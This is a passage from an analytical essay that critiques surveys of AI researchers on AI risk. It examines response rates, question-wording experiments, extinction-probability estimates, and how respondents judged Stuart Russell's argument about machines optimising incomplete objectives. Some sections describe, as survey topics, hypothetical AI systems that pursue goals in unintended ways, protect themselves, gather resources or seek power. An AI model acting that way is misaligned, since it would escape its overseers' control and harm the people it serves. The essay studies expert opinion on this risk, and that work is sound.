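Her argument about vague invitations is stronger. Most people who never opened the 2023 survey had little idea it would cover extinction, so that is unlikely to be why they avoided it. Those who opened it could read three pages before they had to answer anything, and only the third mentioned extinction. The 492 people who left at this stage are the most likely to include offended sceptics. Dietterich may have been one of them, or he may have read the questions elsewhere, since AI Impacts publishes them.

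Grace also acknowledges that some people refused deliberately. In 2024 she gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't answered, and 12 people used it. Two said they wanted to prevent consequences such as advocacy for slowing AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". She suggests such motives might explain about 10% of non-responses, though she doubts the figure is that high and says the effect would be small even if it were.

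Her claims can be turned into rough tests of the 2023 answers on Russell's argument. Each row of the table is based on a deliberately harsh assumption about some of the people who didn't reply, and on the assumption that the rest were similar to the respondents.

| Assumption | At least moderately important | Very important or higher |
|---|---|---|
| None (published result) | 86% | 54% |
| The 10.3% with the most interest all chose one of the top two answers, and should not count | 84% | 49% |
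| 10% of non-respondents refused because of their opinions, and all would have said "no" | 79% | 49% |
| All 492 who opened the survey and left would have said "no" | 73% | 46% |

Grace is right that none of these groups is large enough to overturn the finding that most researchers see a problem worth taking seriously, but any of them could eliminate the smaller majority who call it very important.

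Her replies are weaker for the 2022 survey. She says in the FAQ that the other surveys were very similar to the 2023 one, but her argument that hardly anyone dropped out does not apply to 2022, when 27% of respondents left early. If all of them would have dismissed Russell's problem, counting them would lower the share calling it at least moderately important from 82% to 60%, and the share calling it very important or higher from 58% to 42%.

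### A larger survey with a lower response rate

Grace compares the 2023 survey with one by researchers at University College London to show that her methods are good by the standards of the field. The UCL researchers sent out their survey in the summer of 2024 and first published the results as *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Grace gives its response rate as 4%, against 15% for her own. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the UCL survey, gives 7.6% because it differs from Grace in whom it counts.

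| | 2023 ESPAI | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (18%) | 7,595 (8%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (14%) | 5,318 (5%) |
| Included in the results | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4%) |

Grace compares the surveys using the last row. O'Donovan and colleagues calculate their response rate from the second row, on which Grace's rate would be 18%. Her rate was at least twice the London team's on every row, which is unsurprising, because the London team paid nobody and sent only two reminders. Other surveys of AI researchers have also had low response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues cite one with 8%, and a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers reached 327 of 6,323 people, or 5%. A rate of 15% is good by comparison, but a sample with a higher response rate than others can still be unrepresentative.

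Grace also complains that the London team was not transparent about how it chose its population. The 2026 paper addresses much of this complaint. The team collected 43,325 papers from four AI-related categories of an online archive and invited a random selection of their authors. Like Grace, the team admits that people who choose to answer such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

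The London team's main objection to the ESPAI is its framing rather than its response rate. The team asked researchers an open question, what "one thing" most worried them about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, the category closest to Russell's problem. Both surveys could be accurate, so these results don't show that the ESPAI attracted an unusually worried group. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry most about misinformation, and the ESPAI's respondents in 2023 were more often concerned about false information than about any other scenario on its list. To test for participation bias, the London team would have had to ask its respondents the ESPAI's questions.

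A critic quoted on the forum page *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* proposed a more direct remedy, which was to invite a random sample of perhaps 4,000 researchers and pay them more, say $100 each. The critic estimated that payments for the 2023 survey had cost $138,000, or about $50 for each of 2,778 people, although Grace mentions sending the money to about 2,000. At $100 each, the same sum would pay for about 1,380 answers, a 35% response rate from 4,000 invitations. Random error would be under three points either way, and the range of possible true shares would shrink from 85 points to 65. Higher pay might not bring in that many people, since $100 means little to a well-paid engineer. Grace agrees that paying some respondents much more than $50 and measuring the effect would be a way to learn more about the remaining bias.

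## How question wording changed the answers

Some AI researchers whom Scientific American interviewed about the 2023 survey objected to the framing of its questions. The organisers can test this complaint by randomly assigning respondents to two wordings of a question and comparing the answers. This is easier than checking the complaint about who replied, because they need no information about non-respondents.

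Assigning the wording at random makes the comparison fair. Respondents in 2012–2013 and in 2016 were given different definitions of HLMI, but they were also different kinds of people answering years apart, so it is unclear how much the definition contributed to the difference in their answers. When software splits one set of respondents at random, the two halves should be about equally senior, well informed and worried about AI, and similar in ways nobody has measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

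A test of question wording covers only the people who replied. If two versions of a question differ in several ways, it measures only the combined effect of those differences. It also can't show which version better captures what people really think.

### A year or a probability

The ESPAI teams varied the wording mainly in forecasting questions. In 2016, half of respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, and AI Impacts reports a median of 40. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 40 years, and their median was 30%.

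The second figure should have been 50%. If half of a group expects even odds within 40 years and half expects them later, the group's median probability at 40 years must be 50%. The two answers can be compared this directly only because the team typed 40 years by mistake when it meant to ask about 50, as it did for other milestones.

The same reasoning applies to other milestones and probabilities. In the table, the third column gives the chance implied by the answers of people who named years, and the fourth gives the chance that the other half stated for the same date. All figures are medians. The last row comes from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Tom Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts.

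| Machines can replace or match | Within | Chance implied by people naming years | Chance stated by people giving probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers (2016) | 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Truck drivers (2016) | 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salespeople (2016) | 20 years | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeons (2016) | 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| AI researchers (2016) | 50 years | 50% | 10% |
| Humans at all tasks, HLMI (2016) | 40 years | 50% | 30% |
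| Humans at all tasks, HLMI (2023) | 20 years | 50% | 30% |

Respondents who gave probabilities were more cautious than those who named years in every row of the table except the first. Between 2016 and 2023, the median forecast of the time until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) halved among respondents who named years, but the difference between the two groups' answers stayed exactly the same.

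Grace and colleagues also estimated the effect in 2016 with a regression that controlled for respondents' gender, seniority, citations and region. Asking respondents for years instead of probabilities shortened the forecast for HLMI by about 29%, though this estimate is rough, with a likely range from 1% to 49%. The gap was clearer in 2023, when the survey had over 1,700 answers. Grace and colleagues put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, using answers from respondents who named years, and 34 years away, in 2057, using answers from those who gave probabilities.

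This may be because respondents take hints from the numbers in a question. Ten or 20 years may seem too soon for such a large change, whereas asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it will. Nobody knows which version gives better forecasts, so the ESPAI teams average the two. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, which produces earlier dates. The fair comparison with their poll is therefore the 2016 median from people who named years, which AI Impacts gives as 2057, not the combined figure of 2061.

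### All tasks or all occupations

Asking about jobs instead of tasks produced a much larger gap. Most respondents forecast when HLMI, which covers all tasks, would arrive. A smaller random group forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation within 122 years.

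To get these figures, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, showing the probability rising over time, and averaged the curves. The method isn't responsible for the gap. Among people who named years, the simple medians were 40 years for all tasks and 90 for all occupations. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in every survey:

| Survey | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations | Gap |
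|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Respondents' forecasts put full automation of jobs after HLMI, which is inconsistent. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every job, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. In 2016, even the median forecast for a single job, AI researcher, was later (50 years) than the median for all tasks together (40 years).

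Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so people who feared a war or a collapse might have given later dates for occupations. This can't explain much of the gap. In 2016 the median chance within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations. For disruption alone to account for that, a typical respondent would have to put the chance of avoiding it for 20 years at about one in a thousand.

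In 2023 the team asked people to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Computing and mathematics jobs were named most often, with 91 answers, followed by jobs in the sciences, with 77. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the effect of wording, which is that respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, which robots do badly. If people were thinking mainly of physical work, they should have named plumbers and electricians more often than jobs in computing or the sciences.

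Another suggestion is that respondents took the occupations question to be about whether employers would adopt the machines, although they were instructed to consider only feasibility. This is harder to rule out, because someone who imagines the last surgeon losing her job may well think about patients and medical regulators too.

Question order is a more promising explanation. Before forecasting full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and then a job they had named as one of the last to be automated. In 2016 the median forecast was 100 years for that job and 90 years for all occupations, which was the next question. People seem to have largely repeated the answer they had just given. Respondents to the HLMI question didn't have to picture a particular difficult job first. Still, the late date for AI researchers shows that the effect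 began before anyone named a final occupation. Asking about all occupations without the preceding list would show how much the list matters.

### Pooling the two forecasts

Adamczewski argues that the tasks and occupations questions are two framings of the same question, and that the organisers should combine the answers into one forecast because otherwise readers will choose the date that suits them. As evidence, he looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave either forecast, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. The sample is small, but it fits the way the survey is usually reported, with the 2047 date for tasks as the headline and the 2116 date for occupations left out.

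He gave the two questions equal weight and took the median of the individual curves instead of their mean:

| 2023 forecast, as calculated by Adamczewski | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, earlier method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, earlier method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, his method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's 80% date is earlier than either of the separate ones because he switched from means to medians. Pooling alone could not produce this result. A minority of respondents thought automation very unlikely even centuries from now, which lowers the mean but hardly affects the median. Adamczewski has moderate confidence in pooling and "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

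Pooling the answers makes it harder to quote them selectively, but it doesn't make them consistent. The result also depends on which questions are pooled. The 2023 team used a third method, asking respondents how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. Pooling all three would give another date, and the data provide no basis for weighting them.

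Individual forecasts also varied widely. In Adamczewski's pooled figures, a quarter of experts gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%. He concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided, because part of the spread comes from the wording. Instability is the more serious problem for a reader who wants a date. A larger survey would measure the average of divided opinions more precisely, but it could not find a settled forecast among people whose answers move by decades with the wording.

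### Two questions about extinction

Wording also affected the answers about risk, though much less. In 2022 AI Impacts added two questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents gave the chance that future AI advances would cause it, and the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would. The 2023 team repeated both questions and added a version limited to the next 100 years. Grace and colleagues' results are shown here with those for the older question about the long-run effect of HLMI.

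| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome of HLMI | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 16% | – |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| The same, from failure to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 21% | at least half |
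| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |

The median probability given for human extinction from failure to control AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control of an AI system is only one way AI could destroy humanity, and people could also misuse an obedient one.

Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. AI Impacts suggested two explanations in 2022. The first was chance: the 162 people who got the control question may have been more worried than the 149 who got the other one. The second was the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most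 thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Similarly, a machine escaping human control is a familiar story, so people may have thought extinction more likely when the question mentioned loss of control than when it asked about AI in general.

The wording very probably raised the answers. The gap between the means in 2022 could have been noise, since chance alone would produce one that large about 8% of the time. But the gap reappeared in 2023 with more than six times as many respondents, and chance would produce that one less than 1% of the time. The representativeness heuristic may explain the effect. Another possible explanation is that some respondents took the inability to control AI as given and estimated only what would follow from it.

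The doubled median makes the effect look bigger than it was, since the mean rose only from 16% to 19%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when more than half of respondents answer 10% or higher. In 2023, 51% did so on the control question and 47% on the general one.

The 100-year limit changed the answers little. Either respondents thought most of the danger would come within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

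### The "extremely bad" outcome

All three ESPAI surveys asked about the long-run effect of HLMI in the same words, so the wording can't explain the changes in the answers. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, but the mean rose from 9% to 14%.

Between 2016 and 2022, the mean answer rose sharply while the median stayed at 5%, so the more worried half of respondents must have become much more worried. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance at 0%, and the next quarter put it no higher than the median. Together they contributed at most 1.25 points to the mean of 14%, so the upper half must have given an average of at least 25%. The same reasoning shows that the upper half averaged no more than 18% in 2016.

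The table contains another inconsistency. In 2023, the same respondents gave a mean chance of 16% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances but only 9% for an extremely bad outcome, although the questionnaire gave extinction as its example of such an outcome. A likely explanation is that the outcome question made them divide 100% among five possibilities, three of them neutral or good, whereas the extinction question drew their attention to a single disaster. The outcome question also assumed that HLMI would exist, and a weaker system could conceivably cause a catastrophe too, but it would be strange if this made extinction nearly twice as likely as all extremely bad outcomes of HLMI.

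### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023, commentators summarized the 2022 survey by saying that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction. That figure matches the answers to the question about failure to control AI, which 162 people answered with a median of 10%, so at least 81 of them gave 10% or more.

The small number of answers is a lesser problem. Katja Grace points out in AI Impacts' FAQ that the software chose the people for each question at random, so they are a fair sample of all respondents. With 162 people, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, which is tolerable for a word as loose as "half". In the larger group that answered the outcome question, a similar share, 48%, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

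The claim is misleading mainly because of what it leaves out. The question it cites covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and Grace says there is some evidence that respondents had literal extinction in mind only to a small extent. "AI researchers" should be "respondents", because 83% of those invited did not reply. The claim also uses the extinction question that got the higher answers of the two. The general question, which better matches the phrase "AI would cause human extinction", had a median of 5%.

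About half of the researchers who replied gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something comparably bad. In 2023 that was still true for the question about control, but for the other three questions the share was between 38% and 47%.

### An extra example that changed nothing

Some rewordings had no visible effect. The 2023 survey added an example about bias in AI models to the definition of safety research for half of respondents. Grace and colleagues found that the two halves' answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 56% of the time.

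With 1,329 answers, the test could have detected a fairly small effect. The results are compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.14 standard deviations, or roughly a seventh of a step on the five-point scale.

The extra item was a small change, since every respondent already saw four other examples. It may also matter that respondents chose from labelled answers, such as "more" and "much more", instead of giving a number. The question about Russell's argument also had labelled answers, so its results may be less sensitive to wording than the forecasts, but a single test of a different question is weak evidence for that.

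### One in three hundred thousand

By far the largest framing effect comes from a different study, in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates in 2023 about the risk of extinction in two ways. As AI Impacts describes it, one group first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those from the ordinary question. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, which would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

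The version of the question that got lower answers changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The lightning example may have helped people judge the size of small risks. It may also have worked as an anchor, a number that pulls estimates towards itself whether or not it is relevant. Examples of more likely disasters might have raised the estimates.

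Grace and colleagues accept that something similar could affect AI researchers to some degree, though they expect quantitative training to reduce it. Grace goes further in the FAQ, arguing that someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also answered 10% or more, which can hardly be a clumsy way of writing a tiny number. As far as she knows, nobody has reproduced the effect.

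Her first two points count against the idea that respondents had a tiny probability in mind and rounded it badly. They don't address the possibility that respondents had no number in mind and made one up to suit the question, as the HLMI forecasts suggest many people do.

Her better argument uses the answers of people who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable machines. They have presumably come across other unlikely risks, so if comparisons with lightning drove estimates down, theirs should be low. In 2023 their median for extinction or disempowerment was 9%, compared with 5% for people who had thought little about those effects. But they may have thought about the subject because they were already worried. The ESPAI team could find out whether the comparisons lower its own respondents' estimates by giving half of them Karger's version.

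### Russell's argument

None of these experiments concerned the argument itself. On its page about the 2023 survey, AI Impacts describes almost all of the questions as identical to the earlier ones. The team added a randomly assigned alternative wording for only two questions, the one about safety research and apparently the one about extinction, with its new 100-year limit. The published descriptions of the three surveys include no mention of random variation in the excerpt, the use of Russell's name, or the answer options.

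Nobody knows how much the wording affected the share of respondents who called the problem important. If it raised the share by ten points each time, the true figures for "very important" or higher would be 29% in 2016, 48% in 2022 and 44% in 2023, instead of 39%, 58% and 54%. The rise after 2016 would be the same, but there would no longer be a majority in 2022 or 2023. Keeping the wording constant therefore makes the trend more reliable than the individual percentages. The trend could still be misleading if the effect of the wording changed, for instance because Russell's name carried more weight after he published a popular book in 2019.

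An experiment could test three features of the question at once. The software would randomise separately whether each respondent saw Russell's name or "some people have argued", whether a short objection followed the excerpt, and whether the answers were the existing five or a balanced set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" options and a "don't know". The organisers wouldn't need a large group for each of the eight resulting versions. They could measure the effect of the name by comparing everyone who saw it with everyone who didn't, since the other two features would be equally common in both groups.

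In 2023, 1,322 people rated the importance of Russell's problem. With about 661 in each group, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting an eight-percentage-point difference. The 2022 survey could reliably have detected only a difference of about 17 points, and the 2016 survey only about 21.

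## What agreement meant and how much expertise lay behind it

In 2016, 70% of the researchers who read Russell's argument called the problem at least moderately important, but 63% rated work on it as less valuable than work on other problems in AI. The same people answered both questions, so at least 33% gave both answers (70% + 63% − 100%), which is nearly half of those who called the problem important. The minimum overlap fell to 22% in 2022 and 16% in 2023.

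### Important, but less valuable to work on

A respondent might hold both opinions because the problem seemed too distant for work on it to be useful yet, or too hard for anyone to make progress. Or the respondent might have found the text reasonable, agreed with it out of politeness, and answered more frankly when asked to compare the problem with others.

The answers about hardness suggest that most of these researchers did not think the problem was hopeless. In 2016, only 33% called it harder than other AI problems, and 10% called it much harder. At least 30% of respondents therefore rated the work as less valuable without calling the problem harder. By 2022, the share who called it harder had risen to 57%, but the share who rated the work as less valuable had fallen to 40%, when it should have risen too if hopelessness explained the low ratings.

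Distance probably explains some of the low value ratings, because the question asked about working on the problem "today" and respondents in 2016 gave even odds of HLMI within 45 years. Distance has little bearing on the hardness ratings, since a distant problem can be easy or hard.

Politeness is harder to test. A respondent with no real opinion would probably have chosen the mildest "yes" on importance, as 31% did, and the middle answer on hardness, as 42% did. But 34% called the problem "very important", which was more than politeness required.

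The gap between calling the problem important and valuing work on it may also be partly an illusion. Someone who thinks the problem is moderately important, but that other problems in AI are very important, should rate work on it as less valuable than other work. If only the top two answers on importance count as agreement, the gap almost disappears. In 2016, 39% chose one of those answers and 36% rated the work at least as valuable as other work. The figures were 58% and 60% in 2022, and 54% and 70% in 2023. These totals don't show whether the same people gave both answers, but anyone could check that in the public data.

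The blogger Scott Alexander discussed the gap on Slate Star Codex in 2017, in a post that disclosed his relationship with the survey's lead author. He took the 70% as agreement with "the basic argument" and was surprised that so few respondents put the problem among the most important in the field. His charitable explanation was that researchers found serious problems with machines' goals plausible but saw little point in working on them yet. He also wondered, less charitably, whether they were treating AI risk the way many people treat their spare money, agreeing that it would do more good if they gave it to the poor but keeping it because giving it away would be a lot of work and make them look weird.

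To show how large the gap was, Alexander multiplied three shares. By his figures, 50% of experts saw at least a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years, about 40% thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and 70% accepted Russell's point. The product is 14%, nearly three times the 5% who put the problem among the most important. He admitted that he had no data on individuals and assumed the three opinions were unrelated.

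The first of Alexander's numbers is also too high. According to AI Impacts, among respondents who named years, the median forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within 15 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within ten years was 1%. Alexander seems to have mistaken the average of everyone's forecasts for the typical expert's opinion. He also described Russell's argument more strongly than the excerpt did, taking it to mean that machines would probably become dangerous and hostile without a lot of research. His distance explanation is reasonable, but the numbers don't show that many researchers accepted an alarming argument and then ignored it.

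### What researchers thought others had misunderstood

In 2016, 118 people answered the question about how far concerns about AI risk were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 74 of them went on to describe at least one misunderstanding. AI Impacts sorted the descriptions, and put some of them in more than one category:

| Misunderstanding | Answers |
|---|---|
| Underestimating how far away general AI is at the present rate | 13 |
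| Thinking AI will control people or be in conflict with them | 11 |
| Overestimating the state of the art in other ways | 10 |
| Underestimating the distance to general, open-ended tasks | 9 |
| Expecting humans to become obsolete | 7 |
| Taking too much from fiction | 7 |
| Expecting AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |
| Expecting sudden or surprising events | 5 |
| Thinking AI will go outside its programming | 5 |
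| Taking too much from poor reporting | 5 |
| Equating intelligence with something else | 4 |
| Other ignorance of AI | 4 |
| Underestimating systemic social risks | 2 |
| Overestimating the distance to strong AI | 2 |
| Other | 12 |

Few of these complaints apply to Russell's argument. He had said that he was not concerned about consciousness, and the machine he described causes harm by following its programming too faithfully, not by going outside it. The 11 people who objected to talk of control or conflict come closest to rejecting what he said about machines seeking resources and trying to survive.

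Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, conceded that the question was too broad, because "people's concerns" could mean Russell's worry about badly specified objectives or a reporter's worry about killer robots. She thought the three categories about AI's present abilities expressed a single view, that current systems do well on a few carefully specified tasks and human-level AI is extremely far off. She deferred to the researchers on that and tentatively concluded that general AI was further away than she had thought.

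But Grace also suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the disagreement. She had a weak impression that AI researchers often take it for granted that nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, so when they meet people who are worried now, they assume those people expect dangerous AI soon. This fits the distance explanation for the low value ratings.

Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 55% of respondents still attributed people's concerns to misunderstandings "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". This is consistent with 54% calling Russell's problem at least very important, since a researcher can think that most people worry about the wrong risks and still take one risk seriously.

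### Asking whether the argument is valid

The surveys never asked whether Russell's argument was correct, but the researcher Vael Gates put a similar question to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates randomly selected 92 of them from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. AI Impacts surveyed authors from the same two conferences that summer.

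Gates introduced the argument with the example of an AI system that runs a company and whose owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody yet knows how to translate such wishes fully into mathematics that a machine can optimise. Gates then asked the researchers what they thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems would not optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. The part about danger makes this a stronger claim than "points at an important problem".

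Of the 95 who answered, 55 (58%) said at some point that the argument was valid. But 58 people said at some point that it was invalid, so at least 18 said both in the same conversation. At most 39% said it was valid and never said it was invalid.

Either figure is well below the 82% of 2022 respondents who called Russell's problem at least moderately important. Some of the difference must come from the format, because in a conversation people can think aloud and change their minds. An interviewer who believes in an argument may also draw out more agreement than a questionnaire would, which would make the true gap larger. One person labelled most of the interview answers and could see who had given them, and Gates did not check every label. Despite these weaknesses, the interviews are the best available evidence that a sizeable minority of those who call the problem important do not accept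 the argument for it.

The common objections were:

- Developers will solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work.
- Humans have alignment problems too, so the danger from machines is no worse in kind.
- People will test systems and add safeguards before releasing them.
- Designers will not write objectives that lead to dangerous results.
- Alignment does not have to be perfect.

A researcher who gives the first or third of these reasons could easily call the problem important and still see little value in special work on it. Both reasons are predictions about how developers will behave, not criticisms of Russell's mathematics.

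Gates also explained why a machine might protect itself and gather resources to reach its goal. Opinion was again divided. The usual objections were that designers would choose an objective that avoided the problem, and that people or other AI systems would oversee the machine. Separately, 17 interviewees said that they worried more about people misusing AI than about misaligned machines.

The 2023 ESPAI provides some evidence on the same two parts of the argument. Grace and colleagues asked about 650 respondents how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would "find unexpected ways to achieve goals". "Take actions to attain power" ranked last and was the only trait the median respondent considered less likely than not. Respondents seem to have found it much easier to believe that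 machines will pursue goals in ways nobody intended than that they will seek power.

The argument was new to many of Gates's interviewees. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the usual name for trying to make machines pursue the goals people intend. Of the 55 who called the argument valid, 30 had not heard of alignment. Five or six months later, 51% of the interviewees reported that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Many of the original opinions can't have been very settled if one conversation could have these effects.

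### Language researchers on catastrophe

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a series of contested statements (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). Of those who took a side, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

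The answer scale had two degrees of agreement, two of disagreement and no neutral option. Respondents could also call the question ill-posed, say they knew too little, or decline to answer. The ESPAI questions on Russell's argument offered none of these three options. Some respondents wrote that they would have agreed if the comparison had been with something less extreme than nuclear war, and Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% understates how many were seriously concerned. Others objected to the phrase "AI decisions", because people choose a system's data and design and decide how to use it.

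The statement also covers disasters unrelated to value misalignment, such as a war started by a faulty warning system, so the 36% figure does not measure how many respondents accept Russell's argument. Of the same respondents, 58% agreed that understanding the potential development of AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have thought the subject a priority without finding a catastrophe on that scale plausible. Readers of the ESPAI results often miss this distinction between importance and catastrophe.

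The sample was not random, and 37% of the 327 respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of members of the field's main professional association. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) agreed with the statement about catastrophe more often than others did, so a different mix of respondents could have changed the result by several points.

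### Familiarity with safety concepts

Severin Field tested how well AI experts knew the vocabulary of AI safety in a survey published in 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 answered. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field took part in.

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew at least a fair amount |
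|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (aiming AI at what people would want if wiser) | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of machines with very different goals to adopt the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. It is the second of the two problems in Russell's excerpt. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but that figure counts only those who knew it well or fairly well.

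In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so some respondents must have accepted the idea without knowing the term for it. Many of the experts were also unfamiliar with a term from their own field, empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data. Nearly everyone who trains a model does something of the kind, yet 43% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it.

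Field found that experts who knew the safety terms were more worried, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The link is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Only about 23 people (21%) knew the term well, and if most of the safety researchers were among them, those researchers could have produced much of the correlation. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject.

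An experiment in the middle of the survey is more useful for interpreting the ESPAI. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts and asked for their opinions before and after. One text was an excerpt from the same comment by Russell that the ESPAI teams used. Another was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents rated Russell's text the most plausible and convincing of the four, but none of the texts clearly changed their opinions. We would expect this if people often approve of Russell's argument when they read it but keep their earlier opinions. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed any effect that wasn't large.

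Field's respondents held mixed opinions, like those in the ESPAI. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks overstated, so at least one in five must have agreed with both statements. In addition, 42% thought AGI too far away to be worth worrying about.

### How much respondents had thought about it

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked all their respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. About one in ten said "a great deal". According to the published counts, 1,113 people had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", 621 had thought "a little" or "very little", and perhaps 900 were in between. These counts come from the same table as the doubtful 71% figure, so they may be unreliable too.

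The typical estimate of risk differed little between respondents who had thought more and those who had thought less. Those who had thought more had a slightly higher median for extinction or disempowerment, but the same median for an extremely bad outcome of HLMI. Their median for an extremely good outcome was also higher, at 15% compared with 10%.

Newcomers and people who know the subject roughly agree, which could be a sign that the answers are robust. It could equally mean that thinking about the subject doesn't help much, because there is so little evidence.

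The question also measures the wrong kind of thought for judging Russell's argument. A person can spend years on AI and unemployment without considering what happens when a machine optimises an incomplete objective, and someone who has worked on optimisation for a whole career may never have thought about society.

### The forecasting record

Respondents' forecasts are a more objective test of their judgement, because some of the dates have now passed. Grace and colleagues admitted in their 2018 paper that political experts' forecasts had been worse than crude statistical extrapolation in a long-term study. They hoped AI researchers would do better, because progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular and the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than a single one.

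The 2016 survey's forecasts did fairly well when first scored. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that AI had achieved ten of the survey's 32 narrow tasks by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the median forecasts.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21 according to Levermore, or 0.19 in another version of the analysis. They would have scored worse if all their predicted dates had been 50% further away or a third closer.

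But a forecaster who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave each the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored about 0.22. The experts were right about the overall pace but not much better than that forecaster at predicting which tasks would come first. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The comparison is a little harsh on the experts, because Levermore rounded their probabilities down and whether a lab could have done a task is partly a matter of opinion.

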